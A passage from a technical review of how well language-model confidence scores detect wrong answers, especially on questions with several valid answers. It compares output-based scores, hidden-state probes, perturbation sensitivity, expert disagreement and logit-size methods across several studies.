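On average, all 16 scores did worse on questions with several valid answers than on questions with one. Combining token probabilities with agreement among samples did not prevent this, because valid alternatives lower both. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* likewise concludes that even combinations of scores do not distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

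The models behind these averages differed widely. With several valid answers, the PRR of semantic entropy rose slightly for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.611 to 0.640, and barely changed for Qwen 2.5 14B. For Llama 3.3 70B, it fell from 0.743 to 0.237. This may be because the smaller models have often learned only one of the valid answers and give it every time, whereas a larger model has learned several and spreads its probability over them.

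The PRR of stated confidence fell the most between single-answer questions and those with several valid answers. For Llama 3.3 70B it dropped from 0.764 to 0.076, little better than rejecting answers at random. For GPT-4.1 it dropped from an excellent 0.855 to 0.295, but these figures are imprecise because the model made only 28 errors on the single-answer questions and 44 on the others.

### Two opposite errors

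Goloburda and colleagues plotted the uncertainty scores of right and wrong answers. They found that right answers had higher scores when other answers were also valid, so their scores overlapped more with those of wrong answers.

PRR depends only on the order of the scores, and it changed because the scores rose by different amounts. The increase for each question depends on how many valid answers it has and how many of them the model knows. Suppose a model knows all eight valid answers to one question and gives each a probability of 1/8. Any answer it picks is right and has an uncertainty of ln 8, or 2.08 nats. On another question, the model guesses among three names, each with a probability of 1/3, so its answer has an uncertainty of 1.10 nats. A monitor that rejects the most uncertain answers first will reject the right answer before the guess.

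Input ambiguity has the opposite effect. The models almost never asked for clarification. Llama 3.1 8B did so for 3.5% of the unclear questions, and three of the five models never did. Because they usually settled on one reading instead, their samples agreed and their token probabilities were high. As a result, their answers to unclear questions looked less uncertain than their wrong answers to clear ones. (The prompt told the models to provide only an answer, and the researchers note that better prompts could make them ask more often.)

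A monitor with a single threshold cannot correct both errors. Loosening the threshold to accept the valid answers about desert animals will let through even more guesses about "that region". A stricter threshold would catch some of those guesses but block more of the valid answers.

### Confidence and the frequencies in Wikipedia

Goloburda and colleagues checked whether scores predict wrong answers. Tomov and colleagues instead checked whether they predict the KL divergence from the true distribution, their measure of epistemic uncertainty. This requires a true distribution for every question, which they estimated in four steps:

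1. GPT-4.1-mini rephrased each question to ask for one answer and picked out a keyword, such as "Apple" in a question about who founded the company.
2. The researchers searched about 65 million short passages from English Wikipedia for those that contained both the keyword and a valid answer.
3. A language model checked that each passage supported the fact. A passage that calls Steve Jobs the CEO of Apple contains both names, but it is not evidence that he founded the company.
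4. Each answer's share of the supporting passages became its true probability.

They dropped any question with a valid answer that had no supporting passage. This left 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA, an older dataset of questions that can have more than one reading. The true distributions had an average entropy of 1.11 nats for MAQA and 0.64 for AmbigQA.

To check these estimates, Tomov and colleagues counted again in RedPajama and The Pile, two large collections of text for training language models, and got mostly very similar distributions. The counts can be small. For example, the probabilities for the fire triangle rest on 88 passages. Allowing for chance in the counts made the confidence scores look slightly worse.

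The researchers graded the scores by concordance, the chance that a score ranks a question with higher epistemic uncertainty above one with lower. It can be read like AUROC. The results below are for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The comparison dataset was TriviaQA, whose questions have one right answer.

| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
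| Probability of the most likely answer | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Linear probe of the hidden state | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Small neural network reading the hidden state | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

Iterative prompting tests whether a model changes its answer after the prompt suggests a different one. It was designed for questions with several valid answers, but it did no better than semantic entropy in these experiments. The two methods that read the hidden state were trained to predict epistemic uncertainty from the model's state before it begins to answer. They performed worst on TriviaQA and best, by a small margin, on MAQA. Disagreement among Llama, Gemma and Qwen performed best on TriviaQA but was close to guessing on MAQA.

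The other models gave similar results. Across the base and instruction-tuned versions of all three, no score exceeded 0.65 on MAQA or 0.67 on AmbigQA. Scores on AmbigQA were probably higher because many of its questions have one answer that dominates in Wikipedia, so they are close to single-answer questions.

The scores became less accurate as the entropy of the true distribution rose, and many of them did worse than guessing on the most ambiguous questions. On those questions, high entropy in the model's prediction tended to mean that the model was close to the truth, because many answers were about equally common.

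### Asking for every answer

The original MAQA experiments look much more favourable. Yang and colleagues used 2,042 questions, 642 of which test world knowledge and the rest mathematical or commonsense reasoning. They told the model to list every answer and graded each response by its precision, the share of the listed answers that are right. For comparison, they used single-answer questions from similar sources.

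Peak probability and entropy came from the first token of each listed answer. Consistency measured how closely five sampled responses matched. The table gives AUROCs for the questions about the world. The first two rows are averages over six open models, and the others are averages over five models, including GPT-4.

| Score | One valid answer | Several valid answers | Both kinds mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
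| Peak probability | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Entropy | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Stated confidence | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Consistency | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

Yang and colleagues concluded that entropy and consistency remain useful when a question has several valid answers. In their study, the total probability of the five most probable tokens hardly changed as the number of valid answers rose and the peak probability fell. This is the stable total that Goloburda and colleagues cite. It suggests that models concentrate probability on a few good candidates, however many valid answers there are. But it does not show that the total probability of valid answers is stable, because some of the five tokens may be wrong.

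The problem was different on reasoning tasks, where models that had written out their reasoning and given a first answer were then very confident about every other answer, with peak probabilities often above 0.9. On commonsense questions, the AUROC of entropy fell from 0.61 with one valid answer to 0.54 with several.

Confidence scores are more reliable when a model is asked to list every correct answer than when it is asked to name one. If a model knows the three judges on a television show and names one at random, the entropy of its choice is ln 3, or 1.10 nats. If it lists all three in a random order, the entropy is 1.10 nats for the first name, 0.69 for the second and 0 for the last, or 0.60 on average. The improvement is even greater for scores based on consistency across repeated responses, because the complete list is effectively the single right answer and a model that knows it can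 give nearly the same response every time. Different responses are then a sign that the model is missing something.

### A larger test with one to six valid answers

Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, varied the number of valid answers more precisely. Their benchmark, MACE, has 12,000 questions with one, two, four or six valid answers. A typical question asks for one person who won a certain award between two years, and widening the range of years adds valid answers without otherwise changing the wording. Experts checked that the lists of answers were complete.

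These are the averages for Llama 3.1 70B:

| Measure | One valid answer | Two | Four | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0% | 55.4% | 59.9% | 61.7% |
| Confidence from consistency | 51.3% | 48.9% | 40.2% | 35.9% |
| Confidence from perplexity | 77.6% | 76.4% | 73.0% | 71.0% |
| Stated confidence | 94.8% | 94.7% | 93.1% | 92.3% |

The model was right more often when questions had more valid answers, but every measure of confidence fell. Confidence from consistency was 3 percentage points above accuracy for questions with one valid answer and 26 points below it for questions with six. A monitor that required 45% consistency would therefore be stricter with the questions the model answers better.

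The ranking of answers degraded less. On single-answer questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.79 and consistency had 0.80. On an equal mixture of all four kinds, these fell to 0.73 and 0.75, which is clearly worse but still far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Wang and colleagues also tested scores that the model produces by judging its own answer in a second step. Most of these changed less with the number of valid answers, but they were less accurate to begin with. One closely resembles the stated confidence that Goloburda and colleagues tested. Its AUROC for Llama 3.1 70B fell only from 0.67 to 0.64, whereas the AUROC of stated confidence for Llama 3.3 70B fell from 0.82 to 0.52 in the triplets. The mixture in MACE still contains single-answer questions, which may explain part of this difference but probably not all.

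To reduce the false alarms, Wang and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the sampled answers, even if they have different meanings. A model that splits its probability between two good answers then gets about the same confidence as one that gives a single answer. The summed score had an AUROC of 0.81 on single-answer questions and 0.77 on the full mixture, slightly better than consistency.

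The sum works because models tend to spread their probability thinly over many answers on questions they cannot answer correctly. It would still be close to 1 if a model split its probability between two wrong answers. It could also be too low for a question with 20 valid answers, since a small sample would miss many of them. MACE cannot test for this underestimate because its questions have at most six valid answers.

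### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement is about how to describe the results. Yang and colleagues call entropy useful with an AUROC of 0.68, but that is 0.07 lower than on single-answer questions. Semantic entropy dropped by a similar amount in MACE. Consistency dropped the least in the original MAQA experiments, where the scores compared complete lists.

Like Goloburda and colleagues, Tomov and colleagues asked for one answer, so their much lower results need another explanation. Both teams took questions from MAQA and tested semantic entropy on the instruction-tuned versions of the same three models, but they wanted the score to predict different things.

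| Model | Predicting wrong answers, one valid answer | Predicting wrong answers, several valid answers | Predicting distance from Wikipedia frequencies, several valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.55 |

The first two columns of results are AUROCs from Goloburda and colleagues, and the last is the concordance that Tomov and colleagues measured. The same score predicts wrong answers fairly well but barely predicts distance from the frequencies. The comparison is not exact, because the two teams used different prompts and did not keep exactly the same questions. But the switch from AUROC to concordance matters little. When Tomov and colleagues split questions into high and low epistemic uncertainty and computed an AUROC for the base version of Gemma 3 12B, semantic entropy still reached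 only 0.54 to 0.58 on MAQA.

The two targets can rank models in opposite orders, so the choice of target can also reverse the conclusion about a score. Suppose one model always answers "heat" when asked for one component of the fire triangle. Another model gives heat, fuel and oxygen a probability of 0.2 each and the wrong answer "carbon" 0.4.

| Model's behaviour | Entropy (nats) | Chance of a wrong answer | KL divergence (nats) |
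|---|---|---|---|
| Always "heat" | 0 | 0 | about 1.9 |
| 0.2 for each valid answer, 0.4 for "carbon" | 1.33 | 0.4 | 0.52 |

(The first divergence again gives each missing valid answer a probability of 0.01.) Entropy is higher for the model that makes errors, so it ranks the two models correctly for catching wrong answers but incorrectly for predicting the distance from Wikipedia.

Tomov and colleagues found that the entropy of instruction-tuned models fell to zero on most questions, including ones with several valid answers. This put their predictions much further from the true distribution than those of base models, but it does not necessarily mean their answers were less accurate.

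No study has changed only the target or only the number of answers the model must give. But because the studies share models, the target is the best explanation for the near-chance results. Asking the model for complete lists probably explains why consistency still worked so well in the original MAQA experiments.

### Whether Wikipedia is the right standard

The case for using frequencies is that, with unlimited data, a flexible enough model's probabilities should match the frequencies in its training text. Tomov and colleagues also found that models do better on facts that appear more often. *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) uses the same Wikipedia probabilities and describes them as a measure of ambiguity that does not depend on any model.

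But counting the passages that support a fact does not measure how often people give it as an answer. Wikipedia may connect Elsa with *Frozen* in articles about songs, sequels and theme parks, where nobody is asked to name one princess. A model that has learned its training text perfectly could therefore name princesses in proportions that differ from the passage counts. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models approach these frequencies as their training data grows. The agreement among Wikipedia, RedPajama and The Pile shows that the counts are stable, but not that a model's answers would match them.

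Accurate proportions matter for forecasts. In *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) built simulated cases with exactly known probabilities, because other benchmarks have to estimate the probabilities or rely on whether answers are correct. In one case, a model reads a memo about a company that has a 12.3% chance of defaulting on its debts within a year. A model that gives default a probability of zero makes a serious mistake, even though the company will probably not default. But the company either defaults or does not, so these cases do not test questions with several valid answers.

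Correctness is the better standard for a model that only has to name one valid answer. By that standard, the near-chance scores on MAQA understate how useful confidence is for catching errors, at least for models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The choice of standard matters less for larger models. When Goloburda and colleagues graded by correctness, the AUROC of semantic entropy on questions with several valid answers was only 0.65 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.62 for GPT-4.1.

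### Larger and newer models

Three of the studies found that the problem tends to grow with model size. Tomov and colleagues compared four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. Between the smallest and the largest, the concordance of semantic entropy rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA. A developer who tested only on TriviaQA would conclude that confidence becomes more reliable as models grow.

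In MACE, consistency-based confidence fell by 15 percentage points for Llama 3.1 70B and by 6 points for the 8B version when the number of valid answers rose from one to six. Wang and colleagues attributed the larger model's bigger drop to its greater knowledge. They counted the different answers to which each model gave a probability above 0.1, and larger models had more of them, especially when many answers were valid. The triplets suggest the same explanation, since the scores fell most for the two largest models.

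This may also partly explain why the original MAQA results were mild. Yang and colleagues tested models such as Llama 3, Qwen 1.5 and GPT-4, all released by early 2024, which probably knew fewer of the valid answers than newer models do. Most models in the later studies date from 2024 or early 2025, so they are also well behind current ones.

Most recently, Goloburda and colleagues repeated their test on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, which both reason before they answer. All five scores they could compute without token probabilities did worse on questions with several valid answers. The PRR of stated confidence fell from 0.625 to 0.475 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.478 to 0.209 for GPT-5.6. Counting the different meanings among GPT-5.6's answers gave a PRR of −0.029, slightly worse than random rejection.

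## Probing studies: signals in hidden states and raw scores

Most of the scores in the controlled experiments came from a model's outputs. The impossibility proof does not cover the hidden states and raw logits that produce those outputs, and these may contain information about whether the text allows one continuation or many.

Researchers look for such information with probes, small classifiers trained to predict a label from a model's hidden state. Getting the labels is the hard part, because nobody can go through a large body of text and mark every word that a model should have been able to predict.

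### A larger model in place of the truth

Ahdritz and colleagues, who devised the Vänern example, took their labels from a larger model given the same text. They looked at tokens where the small model's next-token prediction was uncertain. If the large model's entropy was close to zero, the token was predictable, so they labelled the small model's uncertainty epistemic. If the large model's prediction was uncertain too, they labelled it aleatoric. They assumed that larger models, which predict text better, are closer to the true distribution.

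Ahdritz and colleagues illustrate this by comparing two versions of LLaMA, with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, on a Wikipedia passage about Robert Oppenheimer. The passage says that Max Born supervised Oppenheimer's doctorate. Just before "Max", the small model's top candidates were "Max", "Arnold" and "Albert", while the large model was much more certain. The small model's uncertainty here comes from a gap in its knowledge.

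The two models' predictions also differed sharply at a less factual word. The passage says that an approximation "separates" two kinds of motion, but the small model's top candidates for that word were "is", "was" and "describes". Any of these could continue the sentence correctly, so the difference did not come from a fact the small model lacked. The large model may have seen this passage in training. For the main experiments, Ahdritz and colleagues therefore used Wikipedia articles created after the LLaMA models' training data ended.

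### What the linear probes predicted

A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results. It can only find information that the model represents in a fairly simple way. Hidden states from the middle layers worked best.

Ahdritz and colleagues designed their experiments to block two shortcuts. One was that a probe could do well just by recovering the small model's own entropy, because the entropies of the small and large models tend to rise and fall together. To prevent this, they trained separate probes on narrow bands of the small model's entropy, such as 2 to 3 bits (1.4 to 2.1 nats). Within this band, the best threshold on the small LLaMA model's entropy had an AUROC of only 0.54.

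The other shortcut is the preceding token. After a full stop, for example, both models' predictions are usually uncertain. The researchers made each preceding token equally common in the two classes, so that the token alone could not be used to predict the class.

They trained the probes only on Wikipedia and then tested them on other kinds of text as well. These are the AUROCs of the linear probes in the 2-to-3-bit band:

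| Test text | LLaMA 7B, labels from 30B | LLaMA 7B, labels from 65B | Pythia 1.4B, labels from 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Computer code | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| European Parliament proceedings | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Stack Exchange forums | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

The hidden state thus distinguishes tokens with almost the same entropy. The results on code and forum posts suggest that the LLaMA probes learned more than the vocabulary of encyclopedia articles, though the Pythia probe lost much of its accuracy on code.

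A probe could achieve this without detecting ignorance directly. The small model's predictions are uncertain for every token in the band, so the probe only has to identify cases where the next token should be something fixed, such as a surname or a date. This is still useful, because a monitor can treat a low peak probability as a sign of ignorance only in those cases.

The high scores come from an easier task than a monitor would have to perform. Ahdritz and colleagues left out borderline tokens, keeping only tokens where the large model's entropy was either below about 0.2 bits or in the same band as the small model's. When they put the borderline tokens back and divided the classes at 1 bit, accuracy for the 7B and 65B pair fell from about 85% to about 75%.

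The test sets also had equal numbers of epistemic and aleatoric tokens, unlike real text. If only 100 of 1,000 uncertain tokens are epistemic, a probe that classifies 75% of each kind correctly will flag 75 of them as epistemic, along with 225 of the 900 aleatoric tokens. Three quarters of the tokens it flags will then be aleatoric. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that on realistic, unbalanced data their classifiers still miss too many epistemic tokens.

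### When the larger model does not know either

The labels are reliable only when the large model has learned the relevant facts. If neither model has learned who won the 2010 Frank Rosenblatt Award, both have high entropy and the method labels the uncertainty aleatoric. A monitor using a probe that had learned these labels perfectly would treat a guessed name as harmless. The error affects the most obscure facts, which a small model is also most likely to get wrong.

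A larger labelling model would reduce this problem, as Ahdritz and colleagues point out, but the developer of the most capable model has no larger one to use.

The labels also have no category for cases where a question has several valid answers and the small model lacks the knowledge to give one. Suppose a small model is asked for a desert animal and spreads its probability over penguins, otters and moose. A large model that spreads its probability over camels, scorpions and rattlesnakes also has high entropy, so the small model's uncertainty is again labelled aleatoric. The probe learns to detect that many answers are possible, but not whether the small model has learned any of them.

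### The copying test

Ahdritz and colleagues also devised a test that needs neither labels nor a larger model. It relies on language models' ability to use information in their prompts. If a model is uncertain because it lacks a fact, supplying an answer in the prompt should shift its prediction to that answer. The prediction should change less when many continuations are possible and the prompt shows only one of them. For example, a model that has "Sweden has beautiful landscapes" in its prompt can still predict "lakes" when "Sweden has beautiful" appears again.

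Ahdritz and colleagues explain the procedure with made-up probabilities. The model first predicts the word after "Vänern is the largest lake in". For each candidate, the tester then completes the sentence with that word, adds the marker that separates documents in the training data, repeats the unfinished sentence, and computes the entropy of the model's new prediction.

| Completed sentence in the prompt | Sweden | Norway | Europe | Entropy (nats) |
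|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.05 |
| "... in Sweden" | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| "... in Norway" | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| "... in Europe" | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.09 |

The score is the lowest entropy that any of the hints produces, here 0.39 nats. A low score suggests that the uncertainty is epistemic. The test shows only that the model treats the blank as having one answer. It does not identify the right answer, because the model copies "Norway" as readily as "Sweden".

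To check that a model can learn to copy selectively, the researchers trained a small one on artificial yes-or-no questions. One digit in each question showed whether its answer was fixed or drawn at random each time. On unfamiliar questions of both kinds, the model initially gave each answer about 50% probability. After a hint, it adopted the suggested answer to fixed questions, even when the hint was wrong, but stayed near 50–50 on random ones. Ordinary text has no such digit, so a model has to infer the kind of question from the wording.

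On Wikipedia text, the test worked moderately well for LLaMA 7B, with AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.71, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for the model's ordinary entropy. For LLaMA 30B with labels from the 65B model, the AUROC fell to 0.61. This is discouraging, because a test that doesn't need a larger model would be most valuable for the largest models. However, the 65B model may not know enough more than the 30B model, which would make the labels less reliable.

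The test failed on Pythia, where its AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.54 were no better than those of ordinary entropy. Pythia models seem to repeat what is in the prompt regardless of the kind of uncertainty. The LLaMA result also depended on formatting. In a separate comparison, Ahdritz and colleagues found that removing the separator between the two copies of the sentence lowered the AUROC from 0.68 to 0.56. A developer would therefore have to check how each new model copies from its prompt before trusting the test.

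### Why other probes did much worse

The probes that Tomov and colleagues trained were little better than guessing when questions had several valid answers. The two sets of experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Ahdritz and colleagues | Tomov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the probe predicts | Whether a larger model is nearly certain | Distance from answer frequencies in Wikipedia |
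| Where it reads the hidden state | Just before each uncertain token in a text | At the end of the question |
| Data | Running text, without borderline tokens | 468 and 2,553 questions, including close cases |
| Scores of linear probes | 0.87–0.94 on Wikipedia text | 0.56–0.65 |

The most important difference is probably what the probes have to predict. When a model has to name one part of the fire triangle, the first kind of probe only needs to recognise that several words could follow, while the second has to predict how far the model's probabilities for heat, fuel and oxygen are from the Wikipedia frequencies. If the hidden state showed which proportions were wrong, training would normally have corrected them. The hidden state might still show that a topic is unfamiliar, but that is only a rough guide to the size of the error.

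The position of the hidden state may also matter, because at the end of a question a model may be about to write "One component is", several tokens before it names anything. Running text also supplies a label at every uncertain token, so it can provide far more examples than 468 questions. Whether a probe predicts a number or sorts into classes is a less likely explanation, since Tomov and colleagues report that additional tests with classification probes supported their conclusions.

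Tomov and colleagues found that simple probes at the end of a question could not predict distance from Wikipedia frequencies well. This does not establish their broader conclusion that hidden states add no information beyond the model's distribution. In running text, hidden states do help predict whether a larger model will be certain. A monitor must estimate how much of the model's probability lies on valid answers, and neither experiment tested a probe for that.

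### Sensitivity to small changes in the input

Another approach is to disturb the model slightly and see which predictions change. In *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this by changing the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer. One version adds random noise to all the embeddings 20 times and measures how much each generated token's log-probability varies. The adversarial version makes a single small change in the direction that lowers the probability of the whole response, and measures how far each token's log-probability falls.

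The main example is a puzzle about football players who swap positions. At one point, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly writes that Claire is now "left" midfielder instead of "right". Later it begins a sentence with "At".

| Token written | Probability before the change | After the change | Fall in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "At" | 0.252 | 0.248 | 0.02 |
| "left" | 0.773 | 0.696 | 0.10 |

A monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would stop the harmless "At" and let the mistake through. Sensitivity ranks the two tokens correctly. The alternatives to "At" were "After" and "Now", which would have led to much the same sentence.

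To test this more widely, Wen and colleagues collected 600 responses with a reasoning error from each of three models, 300 on competition maths and 300 on logic puzzles. GPT-5.6 marked the first wrong step in each response, and people agreed with it in 94% of the 180 cases they checked. The adversarial method ranked this step among the most suspicious 10% of steps in 34% to 45% of responses, depending on the model and task. Token probability did so in 15% to 27% of responses, and a method that disturbs the model's weights did so in 25% to 29%. The rate for random selection would be about 10%.

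The scores could also help a reviewer choose which steps to check. On 100 precalculus problems, GPT-5.6 checked the most suspicious 10% of steps and suggested corrections, and Llama then revised its answers. Accuracy rose from 43% to 51% when the steps were selected with the adversarial method, but stayed at 43% when they were selected by token probability. The adversarial method added 0.28 seconds to an average generation time of 12.8 seconds, but it needs full access to the model.

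It was much less useful for missing facts. On celebrity biographies, both versions detected false claims with AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.68, while a method that compares several sampled biographies scored 0.78 to 0.89. A model that invents a date may do so consistently despite small changes to the preceding text.

Wen and colleagues did not test questions with several valid answers, where the method could raise false alarms. Flat distributions are more sensitive to noise in the logits for mathematical reasons. If every logit receives independent noise of the same small size, the log-probability of one of four equally likely tokens varies far more than that of a token with a probability of 0.9 and a single rival, with nearly 40 times the variance. "At" was stable because the probabilities of its rivals fell along with its own, but those of "camel" and "scorpion" might not move together.

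The scores are also comparable only within one response. A monitor can use them to choose which step to check first, but it needs another way to decide whether to check the response at all. Wen and colleagues suggest using agreement among sampled answers, but this has the same problem as softmax confidence when a question has many valid answers, because correct samples can differ.

### Sensitivity to changes in the model

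In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) instead consider small changes to the model's parameters. They compute how strongly a token's probability p responds to each parameter, square these values and add them up. The sum, their estimate of epistemic uncertainty, approximates how much p would vary across slightly different versions of the model. They estimate aleatoric uncertainty using the entropy of the distribution and p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 0.5.

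They calculate all three at every step of a model's written reasoning, both for the next token and for the model's final answer. This produces six curves per response. A simple classifier then uses the height, slope and straightness of the curves to predict whether the answer is correct.

On school maths problems, the classifier had AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.81 for five models with up to 8 billion parameters. On logic puzzles, the range was 0.52 to 0.80. For one model, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.80 on the maths problems using only the first 300 tokens of the reasoning, so a monitor could sometimes stop a bad attempt early.

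Classifiers that used only the epistemic estimate did slightly worse than those that used only entropy or p(1 − p), even though the estimate takes more computation. For the final answer, the estimate was on average lower, rather than higher, when the answer was wrong. Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that wrong answers tend to be closer to what the model saw in training. A monitor that treated a low value as a sign of knowledge would then accept answers it should check.

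Their detailed example shows that the curves can also rise when a question is ambiguous. In a problem about rolling a die, the model must say how much more likely one event, with a probability of 50%, is than another, with a probability of 25%. It considers both the difference and the ratio. In the failed attempt, uncertainty rises to about 2.4 times the surrounding level where the model chooses the ratio, which leads it to answer 200% instead of the expected 25%. The model had calculated both probabilities correctly, so the peak marks a choice between two readings of the question. Even larger peaks occurred at the start of the reasoning and at the heading for the final answer, which the researchers attribute to formatting.

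Both datasets have one accepted answer per question, and the classifier learned from right-or-wrong labels. The results therefore support using the curves to predict errors in similar problems. They don't show that the three estimates separate ambiguity from ignorance, and the die problem suggests the estimates may not.

### Disagreement between experts inside a model

Mixture-of-experts language models contain many small networks called experts. At each layer, a router selects a few experts for each token, and the layer adds up their weighted outputs. If the selected experts produce very different outputs, one might interpret this as disagreement, as with several separate models, while needing to run only one model.

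Comparing experts to separate models has a weakness, because each expert supplies only part of a sum, and different parts can belong to the same correct result. Separate models each give a complete prediction, so two different predictions do conflict, but even that disagreement does not reveal ignorance when several answers are valid.

Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (*Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*, 2026) tested this kind of signal on OLMoE, which uses 8 of 64 experts per token, and Gemma 4 26B, which uses 8 of 128 plus one shared expert. They measured the similarity of the selected experts' outputs, the router's uncertainty and how evenly the model used its experts over a response. They also trained a classifier on all these signals and others from hidden states and attention, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. The table gives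 AUROCs for detecting false or unsupported content, averaged over five datasets.

| Signal | OLMoE, whole answers | Gemma, whole answers | OLMoE, tokens | Gemma, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of experts' outputs | 0.397 | 0.717 | 0.442 | 0.437 |
| Entropy of the router's choice | 0.565 | 0.327 | 0.574 | 0.446 |
| Evenness of expert use | 0.599 | 0.824 | 0.561 | 0.626 |
| Trained classifier with all signals | 0.882 | 0.912 | 0.736 | 0.753 |

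Expert disagreement alone is a poor signal. It did worse than chance on individual tokens for both models, and it was useful on whole answers for only one. On Gemma, higher router entropy went with better answers rather than worse ones.

The trained classifier did much better, but it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the experts. HaluNet, a trained detector that uses no expert signals, had AUROCs of 0.851 and 0.901 for whole answers, so the gain over HaluNet was at most about 0.03. Collecting all the signals and running the classifier also about tripled generation time.

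The classifier was trained on answers in which another language model had marked the hallucinated passages. These labels count a true answer as correct no matter how many other valid answers there were, which makes them suitable for training a monitor. But Fonseca and colleagues did not compare questions that have one valid answer with questions that have several, so their results don't show whether the classifier avoids false alarms on questions with several.

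### Reading the size of logits as evidence

The last group of methods uses the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 0.5. On the evidence view, logits of 10 for both mean strong support for both tokens, as when two answers are right, and logits of 1 mean weak support for either, as when the model does not know the answer. If this were correct, a monitor could distinguish ambiguity from ignorance using numbers the model has already computed.

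Medina, Isufaj and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Local and Global Entropy for Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs*, give a formula of this kind, based on the LogTokU method by Ma and colleagues. It turns each of the k largest logits into a positive amount of evidence, and epistemic uncertainty is low when the total is high:

epistemic uncertainty = k / Σ (ln(1 + exp(zⱼ)) + 1)

Adding the same number to every logit makes the difficulty clear. The table shows an example for the prompt "Vänern is the largest lake in", where the logits of Sweden, Norway, Finland and Denmark were 5, 2, 1 and 0 before the addition.

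| Logits | Probability of Sweden | Entropy (nats) | Epistemic uncertainty from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5, −8, −9, −10 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| 5, 2, 1, 0 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 15, 12, 11, 10 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |

The predictions are identical in all three rows, but the supposed epistemic uncertainty ranges from almost its maximum to almost zero. The usual training loss is −ln p for the correct token, so it is identical too. Its gradient with respect to each logit is that token's probability, with 1 subtracted for the correct token. These gradients always add up to zero, so the loss never directly pushes all the logits up or down together.

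The shift can also differ from prompt to prompt. A model computes the logit of token i as wᵢ · h, where h is the last hidden state and wᵢ is that token's row of the output matrix. Adding one vector v to every row changes each logit to wᵢ · h + v · h. The extra term is the same for all tokens, so the probabilities don't change on any prompt. But v · h varies between prompts, so the change can reverse which of two prompts appears to have more evidence. The logits of two models with identical predictions can therefore give completely different indications of where each model lacks knowledge.

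Some developers add a second penalty to the loss that pulls the sum Σ exp(zⱼ) towards 1. This fixes the level of the logits, but if the sum is exactly 1, each logit equals ln p, and its size contains no information beyond the probability.

Despite this objection, the formula could still work in practice if familiar text happens to produce larger logits as a side effect of training. Nothing guarantees that it does, so the question is empirical.

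Medina and colleagues tested three models on six datasets, covering trivia, maths, Arabic questions, longer texts and other tasks. LogTokU had an average AUROC of 0.574 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.655 for the plain average log-probability of the tokens. LogTokU was clearly better in a few of the 18 model-dataset combinations, such as Gemma on maths (0.801 compared with 0.683).

Their own method multiplies entropy by the evidence-based uncertainty, then increases the result if the hidden states scatter in many directions over the course of the answer. Its average AUROC was 0.676, compared with 0.671 without the evidence term and 0.544 without the entropy term. The version with only evidence beat the one with only entropy in two of the 18 combinations, both with the model Qwen 2.5 7B. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the difference was considerable,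 at 0.678 to 0.596. On Gemma's maths answers, entropy did as well as evidence, so the size of the logits does not explain LogTokU's good result there.

*Semantic Energy* also uses raw logits, but combines them with groups of sampled answers that share a meaning. In tests by Fonseca and colleagues, it had an average AUROC of 0.866 on OLMoE, compared with 0.770 for semantic entropy. On Gemma it had 0.475, which is below both semantic entropy's 0.584 and the 0.5 expected from guessing. The size of logits can therefore help detect errors in a particular model, but a developer would have to test this on each model.

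## Training experiments: learning from two independent answers to the same question

Useful signals in hidden states and logits are by-products of ordinary training, so nothing guarantees what they measure. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) instead trains models on two independent answers to every question. If a model learns this task well enough, its outputs can be used to estimate, with a provable guarantee, how far its probabilities tend to be from the true ones.

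### How a model learns to use another answer

Johnson and colleagues compare the model to a student who can peek at someone else's answer. Peeking improves a student's guess only if the student doesn't already know the answer. The training has four steps:

1. Researchers collect two answers to each question from the same source, for example from two experts who do not confer.
2. The model predicts the first answer from the question alone.
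3. It then predicts the second answer from the question and the first answer.
4. Training reduces the usual loss, −ln p, added up over both predictions.

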